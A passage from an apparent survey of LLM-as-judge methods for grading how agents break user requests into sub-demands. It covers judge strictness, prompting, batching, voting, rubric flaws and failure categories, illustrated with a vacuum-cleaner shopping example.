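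Judges also differ in strictness, and the same judge can be strict on one task and lenient on another. In Peng and colleagues' analysis, GPT-5.4 was strict on coding, where it often treated optional conditions as requirements, but lenient on research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was lenient on coding and strict on research reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro was lenient on both.

In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro's completeness judgments differed from the human majority's on seven of 30 answers, and Gemini's were stricter in all seven. Completeness is close to coverage, so this judge might underestimate recall on similar material. Agreement with human graders can vary by task, so benchmark designers should check their judge's strictness on their own items, separately for coverage and correctness.

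### Strict and flexible prompts

One way to correct a lenient judge is to tell it to be strict. Peng and colleagues tested a strict prompt and a flexible one with six models on a fifth of RuVerBench. The strict prompt required explicit and complete satisfaction, while the flexible one accepted equivalent wording. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in points, compared with the default prompt.

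| Judge | Research, flexible | Research, strict | Coding, flexible | Coding, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.8 | −4.0 | −2.5 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.3 | −2.5 | −8.1 | −1.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | +2.4 | −2.9 | −4.1 | −4.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.5 | −2.6 | −5.6 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.7 | +0.4 | −5.2 | +11.8 |

A strict prompt helps a judge that passes too much but hurts one that already fails too much. Peng and colleagues conclude instead that weaker judges are more sensitive to the prompt. The two weakest on coding did gain the most from a strict prompt, but Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six, lost 9.2 points.

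The smaller changes may be noise. Only about 29 items in a fifth of the coding set are labeled "not satisfied", so a different verdict on one of them can move the overall score by one to four points, depending on the category.

Another option is to ask the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. In RubricEval, this raised balanced accuracy by 6.7 points for GPT-4.1 and 8.4 for Qwen2.5-32B when they graded one item at a time. The order may matter less for other judges. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two smaller models and found that giving the verdict before the explanation was the most accurate method in five of eight settings. However, it took the majority verdict of three stronger LLMs as the correct answer, so its accuracy figures measure agreement with those models, not with people.

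### One item per call or several

Grading several items in one call is cheaper because the judge reads the output only once. On RuVerBench, the effect on accuracy depended heavily on the material. For research reports, changes ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. For coding trajectories, Kimi K2.6 lost 20.0 points with just two items per call, and GLM-5.1 lost 35.4 with five. Peng and colleagues suggest that the judge's attention is divided when it must find evidence for several decisions in one long record.

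Grading the whole rubric in one call can lower an LLM judge's score even when the answers are short. In Pan and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% with one rubric item per call and 70.4% with the whole rubric at once, while Qwen2.5-32B fell from 77.4% to 69.9%.

The drop for GPT-4.1 is probably exaggerated. The Easy items were selected as those on which four models, including GPT-4.1, disagreed when they saw the whole rubric but agreed when they judged one item at a time. The drop was 16 points on the Easy items but only 4 on the Hard items. Qwen2.5-32B had no part in the labelling, so its drop of 7.5 points is the better estimate.

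Dücker and colleagues found that batching had almost no effect on their judge's F1, which was 0.870 with four items per session, 0.880 with 16 and 0.858 with 64, while the cost fell from $71.85 to $9.87. This is probably because their judge could reopen a file and run a new check for each item before giving its verdicts, whereas the RuVerBench judges had to answer from a single reading.

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion to Peng and Pan. They compared five grading methods:

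- *Single rubric*: the judge sees the whole rubric and gives one score.
- *List of items*: the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each item in a separate call, and a program adds up the results.
- *Criteria decomposition*: a model splits a general rubric into weighted sub-criteria.
- *Metaprompting*: a model rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- *Prompt optimisation*: a program searches for the wording that works best on artificial examples.

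They applied these methods to expert-graded school essays, biology answers, records of agents ordering DNA, and chatbot replies to harmful requests. The single rubric usually had the smallest error. The next table shows results for the 48 biology answers, whose rubrics have 1 to 22 items. The error is the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' score, as a share of the scoring scale.

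| Judge | Single rubric | List of items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 |

Of the five models, all now old, the list of items helped the three smaller ones and slightly hurt the two larger ones. With so few answers, only the improvement for Claude 3.5 Haiku is clearly more than noise.

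Dev and colleagues measure the error in the total score, so their result conflicts less with the other studies than it seems to. Suppose an answer meets six of ten items, and the judge wrongly passes two and wrongly fails two others. The total is still six, so the error is zero, although four verdicts are wrong. The single rubric can therefore be the best method for estimating the total score even if it is poor at identifying what an agent missed.

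The results for the more elaborate methods are clearer. On replies to harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.098 with the single rubric to 0.235 with criteria decomposition and 0.436 with metaprompting. Automatically splitting or elaborating a rubric can change what it measures, which is a different problem from grading existing items separately.

Dev and colleagues also ran a small pilot with non-experts. Three administrative assistants graded 47 essays each, and three research assistants graded the biology answers. After adjusting for differences between graders, GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than theirs on essays. On biology it was 1.5 points lower, which was not statistically significant. GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much as the human graders, but doing better than six non-experts is weak evidence that it grades well.

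Grading one item per call is the sensible default for a breakdown, because breakdowns are short and batching saves money mainly by not resending a long document.

### Repeated votes

An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same item, so some benchmarks run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. On RuVerBench, majority voting gained at most 1.2 points for research reports. The gains on coding were larger, and most of the improvement came from the first three to five votes. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 3.3 points with three votes, 4.3 with five and 4.0 with nine.

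Peng and colleagues explain this with the chance *p* that a single vote is right. If the votes are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

| Chance that one vote is right | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% |

Voting makes a judge more reliable on items it usually gets right but worse on items it usually gets wrong. GPT-OSS-120B was usually wrong on about a fifth of the coding items. It gained 0.6 points with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine.

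Running the judge several times also adds little if its verdicts rarely change. In *Rubricon* (2026), a study of automatically generated rubrics, GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of items across eight runs. This figure measures consistency, not accuracy, since a judge can make the same mistake in every run.

Votes from different models can correct mistakes that one model makes every time, but only if the other models don't share them. On 506 human-labelled examples, Pan and colleagues found that when four different models agreed, they were right 96.6% of the time. When they disagreed, the majority was right only 69.5% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the best single judge. Rao and Callison-Burch likewise found that no panel was significantly more accurate than its best member.

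A better use of several models is to decide which items people should check. The benchmark can accept the models' verdict when they agree and have a person decide when they don't. People would still need to check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, because otherwise they would never see a mistake that all the models share.

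## When the reference rubric is the problem

When a rubric item is vague, an LLM judge and a human can both grade carefully and still disagree. A rubric can also omit something the user needs, or accept only one of several good ways to break down the request. A better judge doesn't fix these faults. Published rubrics contain them too, and Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the source rubrics when they built RuVerBench.

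### Vague and badly divided items

R4 in the vacuum rubric, "light enough for a bad back", is vague because it sets no weight limit, so graders may disagree about any figure the agent proposes.

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested one remedy, adding examples to rubric items, on agents that write research reports. The benchmark has 101 prompts and 2,593 rubric items. One person drafted each prompt and its rubric, a second reviewed them, and a third made the final check. No LLM wrote any items. The rubric writers were skilled at designing tasks but not necessarily specialists in the topic.

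Nine annotators and three LLM judges graded 303 reports. The measure of agreement was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each verdict.

| Rubric | Agreement, two-level grading |
|---|---|
| Without examples | 0.70–0.73 |
| With short examples | 0.72–0.76 |
| With short examples, then expanded by an LLM | 0.51–0.56 |

Short examples, such as the name of a relevant study, raised agreement by 1 to 3 points. Having an LLM expand and rephrase the items lowered it by 19 to 22 points, almost to the 0.50 expected from guessing between two equally common verdicts. More detail therefore helps only if it preserves the meaning. The human graders probably used the original wording, so a judge that faithfully applied the rewritten items would disagree with them wherever the rewriting had changed a requirement.

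Sharma and colleagues also compared two grading scales. With three levels (satisfied, partially satisfied, not satisfied), agreement was 0.53–0.57. Counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied" raised it to 0.72–0.76. Some of this rise is due to chance, since guessing scores about 0.33 with three equally common verdicts and 0.50 with two. Correcting for chance reduces the average advantage of two levels from about 19 points to 14, which is still large. The three agents ranked in the same order on both scales.

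Yes-or-no verdicts therefore seem better for grading a breakdown. If graders often want to give half credit for an item, as when an agent lists only "lifts cat hair" for R3, splitting the item is better than adding a middle grade.

*LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) compared rubrics written by LLMs with rubrics written by front-end engineers. Agents turned website and app designs into working pages, and three LLM judges scored 92 runs twice, once with eight LLM-written rubrics and once with the engineers' four. The engineers based theirs on events that a judge can find in the record of a run, such as the agent creating a file of colours and styles before building any components.

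| Pair of judges | Kappa, LLM-written rubrics | Kappa, expert-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Claude and GPT | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Almost all of the gain comes from the two pairs that include Gemini. The number of rubrics also changed when experts wrote them, so expert writing may not be the only cause. LLM scores for the finished pages also agreed poorly with a human expert's ratings on individual runs (kappa of 0.08).

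A rubric author can check for vague items before using the rubric. Mehta and colleagues grade a reference answer by hand and check that the LLM judge gives the same verdicts. They then edit the answer so that the correct verdict on an item flips, and check that the judge's verdict flips too. One item required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge counted "his heart" as a violation. After the author defined alliteration as the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds, the judge graded both the original and the edited answer correctly. The same test works for a breakdown. Deleting the entry about weight should change the verdict on R4 from covered to not covered, and changing $300 to $200 should do the same for R5.

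They divide items to "maximum viable atomicity", the smallest unit that is still meaningful. Splitting R5 into "sets a price limit" and "the limit is $300" goes too far, because an agent that sets a $200 limit would earn half the credit for a wrong requirement. They also restate the user's intent in their own words before writing any items, and they put the correct answer into factual items so that the judge doesn't have to recall it.

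Mehta and colleagues tested their rubrics by training a 4-billion-parameter model on about 900 prompts, with the share of rubric items satisfied as the reward.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Items satisfied on held-out prompts | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| Tasks passed on AdvancedIF | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| Tasks passed on MultiChallenge | 41.1% | 51.2% |

Other research groups built AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge, so the model learned more than the habits of one team's rubrics. But Mehta and colleagues trained only one model, once, and didn't compare it with one trained on rubrics that break their design rules. So the results show that the rubrics are useful for training, but not which rules matter.

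### Incomplete rubrics

Suppose the agent adds D6, "usable without bending down", to the vacuum breakdown. That is a sensible requirement for someone with a bad back, but the judge marks it incorrect because no reference item supports it.

| Reference rubric | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 to R5 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 0.44 |
| R1 to R5, plus "usable without bending down" | 4/6 | 3/6 | 0.57 |

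With the shorter rubric, the agent would have scored higher by leaving D6 out, since its F1 was 0.48 before.

Such gaps appear to be common. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write rubrics for 1,500 prompts that already had expert rubrics, then measured the share of the model's items that were valid and relevant but absent from the expert rubric. The share was 9–11% according to one LLM judge, depending on how the model wrote the rubric, and 22–27% according to another. If breakdowns of requests are similar, a grader could mark between a tenth and a quarter of an agent's sub-demands as errors although nothing is wrong with them. The wide range shows how hard it is to decide what is valid, and no person checked the judges' verdicts.

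One way to find gaps in a rubric is to compare it with the prompt, as the program described in *Rubricon* does. A model writes five draft rubrics, and the program selects the one whose items best separate a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then splits the prompt into single requirements, marks each as covered, partially covered or uncovered, and writes new items for the gaps.

To measure the gain from each step, the study ranked answers from eight models with the generated rubric and with an expert rubric, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

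| Stage of the rubric | Correlation with expert ranking | Average number of items |
|---|---|---|
| Selected draft | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| Add items from the other drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Add requirements missing from the prompt check | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Add flaws found in deliberately bad answers | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| Add gaps found in an answer written to satisfy every item | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Remove misleading items | 0.408 | 26.7 |

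The prompt check added less than one item per rubric and didn't improve the correlation. The drafts probably included most of the explicit requirements already. Looking for flaws in bad answers helped more, perhaps because it can reveal requirements that nobody wrote down. But a new item that all eight answers satisfy can't change their ranking, so the correlation doesn't capture some improvements in coverage that would matter for a breakdown.

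A second round of additions and removals raised the correlation to 0.428. The best competing method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), reached 0.393. RRD comes from *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026).

RRD starts with a draft rubric and eight sample answers. If more than two of the answers satisfy an item, a model splits that item into narrower ones. RRD discards new items that duplicate others or favour a weaker model's answers, and it stops after 15 rejected proposals. The average rubric grows from 7.4 items to about 20.

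Shen and colleagues tested the rubrics on JudgeBench, where a judge has to pick the better of two answers. These are the results with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% |
| Written from the prompt and sample answers | 66.8% |
| RRD, all items weighted equally | 70.0% |
| RRD, less weight for overlapping items | 73.3% |

Sample answers made by far the largest difference. Splitting and filtering added only about 3 points (11 of the 350 pairs) over a rubric written from the same kind of material, and adjusting the weights added another 3.

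RRD also has a different purpose from grading a breakdown. It splits items that many answers satisfy, because those items don't help tell the answers apart. But "cordless" belongs in the vacuum rubric even if every agent gets it right.

Qian and colleagues found direct evidence of this problem. When they selected items only by how well they separated answers and how consistently two judges scored them, 17.8% of the selected items were invalid. Their own method therefore checks meaning first:

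1. A model splits a broad parent item into narrower ones that "jointly preserve and cover" its meaning. Each must be a necessary part of the parent.
2. A validation step rejects any split that loses part of the parent, repeats itself or contains vague items.
3. Two judges score six sample answers with each remaining split, and the program keeps the split that works best.
4. A final check looks for missing requirements in the whole rubric.

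On five of six tests of picking the better answer, these rubrics scored 3.7 to 7.0 points higher than rubrics written in one step. On the sixth, they scored 0.6 points lower. Qian and colleagues tried removing the checks on meaning on four of the tests, and accuracy fell on all four, by 1.5 to 14 points.

The evidence that splitting improves coverage is weaker. In an earlier experiment, Qian and colleagues compared rubrics that a model wrote as a plain list with rubrics it built by splitting broad items, without the later checks. The figures are the share of expert items each rubric covered.

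| Method | DeepSeek as judge | Llama as judge |
|---|---|---|
| One list | 52.2% | 42.1% |
| Several lists, average | 56.8% | 41.1% |
| Splitting | 57.4% | 43.9% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that splitting is better even with the same number of model calls. But they averaged the coverage of the separate lists instead of combining their items. The average coverage of several lists should be about the same as the coverage of a single list, so the 4.6-point difference between the first two rows under DeepSeek is unexplained. That difference is almost as large as the apparent benefit of splitting. A combined list would be a fairer comparison and might cover more than either.

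Their example also shows how splitting can add requirements. A student asks how a text connects to both Chapter One and the Prologue of *Hidden Figures*. The method correctly separates the two connections, but it also adds an item the student didn't ask for, which requires details from the article to support the first connection. If a reference rubric for breakdowns had the same flaw, an agent that listed exactly what the student asked for would lose recall.

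### Several valid breakdowns

A rubric can be clear and complete for one approach and still reject another good one. A buyer with a bad back could choose a light stick vacuum or a self-emptying robot vacuum that needs little lifting. R4 covers only the first option. Adding the robot's features as further requirements would make matters worse, because a good breakdown for either option would then miss the other's requirements. AutoEval's optional states caused a similar problem by penalising agents for taking a shortcut.

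*DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) handles this by adding a layer to the rubric. It includes 100 open-ended data-analysis tasks. Experts divide each task into requirements and sub-requirements, then list one or more valid *paths* for each sub-requirement. Each path has its own rubric items. The judge picks the path that best matches the agent's work and scores only that path's items. The average task has 5.7 sub-requirements and 12.7 paths, or about two paths per sub-requirement.

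In the vacuum rubric, the sub-requirement "suits a bad back" could have these paths:

| Path | Items |
|---|---|
| A: light stick vacuum | Low total weight; low weight in the hand |
| B: robot vacuum | Runs without pushing; empties itself |

An agent that lists both items on path B scores 2/2. On a flat list of all four items it would score 2/4.

Each path must be a different strategy, not a less complete version of another. For example, if the task calls for analysing all provinces, analysing only some of them doesn't count as a second path. Otherwise, an agent could get full marks for an incomplete answer.

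Lei and colleagues looked for missing paths by checking that their lists covered every strategy in sample outputs from five LLMs. A new model may still use a strategy that isn't listed, so for the most open-ended tasks the judge can give credit to an unlisted method if it suits the question, the agent carries it out correctly and the conclusions follow from the results. This makes the rubric fairer but leaves more to the judge's discretion.

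In a test on 300 responses, the judge agreed with human experts on individual items at a weighted kappa of 0.83, compared with 0.91 between humans. The extra layer therefore doesn't prevent reliable grading. But Lei and colleagues didn't test the same rubrics without the extra layer, so the size of its benefit is unknown.

DAComp scores finished analyses. Using its paths to grade breakdowns would require another rule, because an agent could list the items on both paths and get full recall whichever one the judge selects. The correctness pass should use the same path as the coverage pass, so that items from the other path count as errors.

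### Requirements the user never stated

A reference rubric is unfair if it contains requirements the agent could not have discovered. Du and colleagues address this problem by attaching source tags to their 6,645 rubric items.

| Source | Number of items | Average per task |
|---|---|---|
| The request | 3,993 | 6 |
| The user's stored profile | 1,326 | 2 |
| The user's reply to a question | 1,326 | 2 |

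The tags show which items are fair to grade against at each stage. If the agent writes its breakdown before it has opened the profile or asked anything, it can know only the six items from the request. A perfect breakdown would have a recall of 6/10 against the full rubric, but 6/6 against those six items. If the agent writes the breakdown later, it is fair to grade against all ten items, and low recall on the other four means that the agent didn't look for the information or didn't use it.

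A source tag is useful only if the information is actually in that source. Du and colleagues fix each expected value in code before a model writes the request, the profile or the replies. Automated checks then verify that hidden values don't appear word for word in the request, and another check confirms that the three sources together support every item. Only 662 of 921 generated tasks passed validation. The simulated user answers a question only if it contains certain keywords. In a sample of 651 well-aimed questions, 24 (3.7%) didn't trigger the intended reply, so the agent occasionally loses credit for a requirement it did ask about.

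Even with source tags, graders may disagree about how much an agent should infer from a request. If a user has a bad back, bending down matters whether or not the request mentions it, but some graders may think a good breakdown can leave it out. Sharma and colleagues give each rubric item a weight and treat only the items with the highest weights as mandatory. In their results, optional items account for most of the failures on implicit requirements.

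The rubric could include optional items, much like TREC's "okay" nuggets. An optional item could support a sub-demand in the correctness pass but would not count in the coverage pass. If "usable without bending down" were optional, D6 would count as correct, but leaving it out would not lower an agent's coverage score.

### Experts or models as rubric authors

Most of the evidence favours human-written rubrics. In *LH-Bench*, judges agreed more with each other on the engineers' rubrics. In *ResearchRubrics*, agreement with people fell sharply when an LLM rewrote the items. Mehta and colleagues cite a result from *RubricBench*, where the same judge was about 27 points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones.

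Some comparisons favour people by design, though. *Rubricon* treats the expert rubric as the right answer when computing correlations, and Qian and colleagues do the same when computing coverage, so a model gets no credit for noticing something the experts missed.

Expert rubrics can have faults too. *Rubricon* excluded one benchmark's chemistry tasks because the expert rubric items were vague and inconsistent about numerical precision. It also found that HealthBench's human-written answers don't score highly on the benchmark's own expert rubrics.

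Qian and colleagues report that their generated rubrics are better for training than the "expert" rubrics in the OpenRubrics dataset. A model wrote the OpenRubrics items, so this result isn't evidence against rubrics written by people.

The main argument for automation is that writing rubrics by hand takes so long. Sharma and colleagues needed over 2,800 hours for 101 prompts, or about 28 hours per prompt. A model can draft a rubric in minutes, but a draft based only on the prompt may be worse than no rubric, as the 42.9% on JudgeBench shows. *Rubricon* itself recommends that experts review and improve its rubrics.

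A sensible compromise is to have models propose missing items, splits and alternative paths, and have people decide which to accept. For breakdowns, the sub-demands that the judge rejects are another source of missing items. A person can read a sample of these from several agents and add the sensible ones to the rubric, perhaps as optional items. The benchmark's maintainers then have to regrade every agent with the new rubric, so that agents graded earlier get credit for the added items too.

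## Missing, incorrect or both: which failure categories are useful

Precision and recall show how much of a breakdown is wrong. To improve an agent, a developer also needs to know what kind of mistake it makes. The simplest categories come from turning the correctness and coverage passes into two yes-or-no tests:

| | Breakdown covers every reference item | Breakdown leaves an item uncovered |
|---|---|---|
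| Every sub-demand is correct | Pass | Missing only |
| At least one sub-demand is incorrect | Incorrect only | Both |

No published benchmark appears to use exactly these labels, but any benchmark that keeps the verdicts from both passes can assign them without further grading. An empty breakdown is labeled "missing only" because it contains nothing incorrect.

A single pass-or-fail grade for correctness and coverage doesn't show whether a failed breakdown was missing something, incorrect or both. For *Natural Language Decomposition and Interpretation of Complex Utterances* (2023), one researcher checked whether 40 lists of steps were "sufficient and correct". A program had written the lists for requests such as scheduling meetings. Of the 40 lists, 34 (85%) passed and six failed. In one example the program left out a meeting's length, but the combined figure doesn't show how many of the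 six failures were omissions.

*Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025) has the closest published scheme. It sorts the requirements that coding agents failed to implement into missing (32.4%), incorrect (34.1%), incomplete, and broken by a fault elsewhere in the program. Each label describes one requirement, so the scheme doesn't need a "both" category. But it labels only required features, so it has no category for features that nobody asked for.

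### Two causes of "both"

Suppose two agents produce better breakdowns of the vacuum request than the original one. Agent A gets everything right except the price limit. Agent B gets the price right but leaves out weight and adds a HEPA filter.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared entries | Cordless, lifts cat hair, does not clog, small storage | The same four |
| Other entries | Light enough for a bad back; at most $200 | At most $300; HEPA filter |
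| Incorrect sub-demand | At most $200 | HEPA filter |
| Uncovered item | R5 (price) | R4 (weight) |
| Precision | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Recall | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| Label | Both | Both |

If a match requires equivalence, Agent A's one mistake, the $200 limit, counts both as an incorrect sub-demand and as a failure to cover R5. Agent B made two unrelated mistakes but gets the same scores and label.

The labels also depend on the matching rule. If coverage requires only entailment, agent A gets "incorrect only", because a $200 limit entails a $300 limit. A $400 limit would get "missing only" under the same rule.

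When matching requires equivalence, the name "incorrect only" is misleading. A requirement that the agent misstates fails both the correctness and coverage tests, unless the agent also states it correctly elsewhere. "Incorrect only" therefore usually means that the agent added something rather than misstated one of the user's requirements.

Speech recognition has the same problem. If a program writes a period where the reference has a comma, *End to End ASR System with Automatic Punctuation Insertion* (2020) asks whether that is one error or two, an extra period and a missing comma. The *slot error rate* has a separate category for substitutions, so a grader can count it once:

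slot error rate = (substitutions + omissions + additions) / number of reference items

Agent A has one substitution and scores 1/5, or 0.20. Agent B has one omission and one addition and scores 2/5, or 0.40. Both have an F1 of 0.82, because a substitution lowers both precision and recall, while an omission lowers only recall and an addition lowers only precision. *A survey of modern optical character recognition techniques* (2014), which credits a similar formula to Makhoul, notes that such a rate can exceed 1. An agent that adds enough unnecessary requirements could therefore score worse than one that returns nothing.

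### Linking sub-demands to reference items

To tell agent A's mistake from agent B's, the grader has to record which sub-demand corresponds to which reference item. The judge could return "incorrect, closest item R5" for the $200 limit and "not covered, closest entry D4" for R5. A program can then classify each mistake:

| Mistake | Pattern in the verdicts | Example | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|---|
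| Omission | Uncovered item with no related sub-demand | Nothing about weight | Have the agent go through the request phrase by phrase |
| Partial coverage | Uncovered item related only to correct sub-demands | "Lifts cat hair", but nothing about clogging | Have the agent list every part of a compound need |
| Distortion | Uncovered item related to an incorrect sub-demand | $200 instead of $300 | Compare each value with the request before searching |
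| Addition | Incorrect sub-demand with no related item | HEPA filter | Have the agent quote the words behind each entry |

The label "both" doesn't show that the original vacuum breakdown contains two omissions, one distortion and one addition. The fixes in the table are reasonable starting points, but they are untested.

LLM judges can produce such links. *SLR-Eval* (2026) builds a benchmark from 58 design proposals for open-source software such as Linux and Python. An agent reads the first draft of a proposal, lists its deficiencies and suggests revisions. LLM judges compare the agent's list with the points that expert reviewers raised at the time. For each expert point, a judge returns a verdict and the numbers of up to three related entries in the agent's list. Several entries can together satisfy one point.

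*SLR-Eval* works like a coverage pass with links, but it does not grade entries that match nothing, because they may be valid points that the experts missed. It therefore has no category for additions. *ShoppingComp* grades both directions, but its judge returns only a score and a written analysis, so any links would have to be extracted from that text.

### False labels from judge errors

One wrong verdict can change the label of a whole breakdown. Suppose a perfect breakdown has five sub-demands for five reference items, and the judge gets each of the ten verdicts right 95% of the time, independently. The chance that it makes no mistake in the correctness pass is 0.95⁵, or 0.774, and the same applies to the coverage pass. The chance of a pass is therefore 0.774 × 0.774, or about 60%. The other labels follow in the same way:

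| Judge's accuracy on entries that deserve to pass | Pass | Missing only | Incorrect only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 81.7% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 5.1% |
| 85% | 19.7% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 30.9% |

Even at 95%, four in ten perfect breakdowns get a failure label.

The 85% row is realistic for some tasks. Two people independently graded 852 verdicts for *SLR-Eval* and agreed on 763. The combined verdict of nine LLM judgments matched theirs on 95.8% of those 763. In all 32 mismatches, the LLM judges withheld credit that both people had given, so combining nine judgments did not remove their shared strictness. The published rates imply that both people gave credit in about 211 cases, so the judges wrongly failed about 15% of them. That 15% is the relevant error rate for a perfect breakdown, since every entry deserves credit.

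Short shopping requirements are easier to compare than technical arguments. In ShoppingComp, the judge failed only about 2% of the human experts' entries. Even if all of those verdicts were wrong, about 82% of perfect breakdowns would still pass at that per-entry error rate.

Judge errors also cause some breakdowns with only one type of failure to be labeled "both". Suppose a breakdown omits one of five items and states the other four correctly. A judge with 95% accuracy labels it "missing only" 78% of the time and "both" 18% of the time. If the breakdown instead covers all five items but adds one unnecessary requirement, the judge labels it "incorrect only" 74% of the time and "both" 22% of the time. A large share of "both" labels may therefore show little about the agent.

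In practice, the judge's errors aren't fully independent. If the judge misinterprets R5, it may fail both the item and the sub-demand that states it, so a breakdown that should pass is labeled "both". A benchmark can measure the combined effect of these errors by having the judge grade breakdowns that people have checked and found perfect, such as reworded copies of the reference rubric, since any failure label on these is a judge error.

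### Missing or contradicted

Another way to separate omissions from distortions is to give the judge more verdicts in the coverage pass. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi et al., 2026) does this in GAMUT, a benchmark of 1,813 questions about photos, most of them taken with smart glasses. The judge compares each answer with about 15 checks and marks each check "meets" (1 point), "partially meets" (0.5), "missing" (0) or "contradicts" (−2).

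The penalty is there because a cautious answer that leaves out a fact would otherwise score the same as a confident answer that gets it wrong. If *M*, *P*, *S* and *C* are the numbers of the four verdicts in that order, then

score = (*M* + 0.5*P* − 2*C*) / (*M* + *P* + *S* + 2*C*)

In GAMUT, an answer that meets six of ten checks and omits the other four scores 6/10, or 0.60. If it contradicts those four instead, it scores (6 − 8)/(6 + 8), or −0.14. GAMUT calculates this score separately for three levels of importance and takes a weighted average.

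Models with similar scores can have different profiles. These three models are no longer current:

| | Score (%) | Meets (%) | Partially meets (%) | Missing (%) | Contradicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 55.2 | 11.5 | 29.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 34.2 | 29.7 | 12.6 | 54.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 33.0 | 39.4 | 12.1 | 39.8 | 8.7 |

Qwen3-VL meets more checks than GPT-4o but contradicts more than twice as many, and the two effects almost cancel out. A developer would fill gaps in GPT-4o's answers, but with Qwen3-VL would also have to correct false statements.

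On the original vacuum breakdown, this judge would presumably mark R4 as missing and R5 as contradicted, so it can tell an omission from a distortion without any links. It would still not catch the HEPA filter, so a breakdown also needs to be checked for correctness.

The −2 penalty makes less sense for grading how an agent breaks down a request. A false fact is usually worse than a missing one, but an incorrect $200 limit probably does less harm than a missing weight limit. The harm depends more on the requirement than on the type of mistake.

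It is also unclear how reliably judges distinguish missing points from incorrect ones. Three judges ranked the 14 models on GAMUT in nearly the same order, but rankings depend on overall scores, so they don't show whether the judges agreed on individual verdicts. In *SLR-Eval*, agreement among the nine judgments fell only from a kappa of 0.836 to 0.819 when "contradicted" became a separate verdict. But contradictions are rare, so the overall kappa would stay high even if judges often disagreed about them. Grok 4.6 had the most, at 2.1 per task out of an average of 30 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 had 1.2. The human graders marked points only as satisfied or not, so their grades can't be used to check the distinction either.

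### Different kinds of omission

Omissions are common in other kinds of output too. Every model tested on GAMUT had far more missing checks than contradicted ones. *Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation* (2026), which tests how well models design software from a list of requirements, found that the models often left out important requirements but rarely made unsupported inferences. If breakdowns follow the same pattern, "missing" will be the largest category, so it helps to know why an item is missing.

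*SLR-Eval* puts omissions alongside three other categories. The vacuum examples show how they might apply to a breakdown.

| Category | Meaning | Vacuum example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The text leaves out something necessary | No weight requirement |
| Ambiguity | Reasonable readers could understand it in different ways | "Comfortable to use" |
| Inconsistency | It conflicts with itself or with the existing system | "At most $200" and "at least $500" |
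| Ineffectiveness | Following it exactly would still not achieve the goal | "At most 10 kg" for a bad back |

An example of ineffectiveness is a proposal meant to stop two computing jobs from blocking each other. If each job needs four GPUs and only four are available, the method can still give each job two and leave both waiting.

Omissions make up 58.0% of the 904 deficiencies in the benchmark's original proposals, though this share depends on the judgment of the LLM that assigned the categories. It does not measure mistakes in the agents' lists. The agents had to find the deficiencies in the proposals, and they did worst on omissions, finding only 22.8% of them on average. Telling an agent to review its own breakdown for gaps may therefore not help much. Even when agents correctly identified a deficiency of any kind, their revisions met only 47% of the related criteria.

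A single category such as "missing details" can cover failures at different stages. *Small Models, Big Results* (2025) describes a program that summarises each screen a person visits on a website or phone, then infers the person's goal from the summaries. In 20 examples that the researchers read by hand, the first stage left out important details six times, and the second stage dropped details from the summaries eight times. If the first stage leaves out a travel destination, improving the second stage can't recover it.

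For agents that search and use tools, *EverydayBench* (2026) makes a similar distinction. If an answer leaves out something the user needs, the judge checks the agent's files, messages and tool calls, then chooses between "does not look into the need" and "looks into the need, does not report it". An agent that never checked any vacuum's weight failed to recognise the need, while one that looked up the weights but left weight out of its breakdown recognised the need but failed to list it. EComAgentBench's source tags can narrow the cause further by showing where the agent could have found the requirement.

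### Categories that graders can apply

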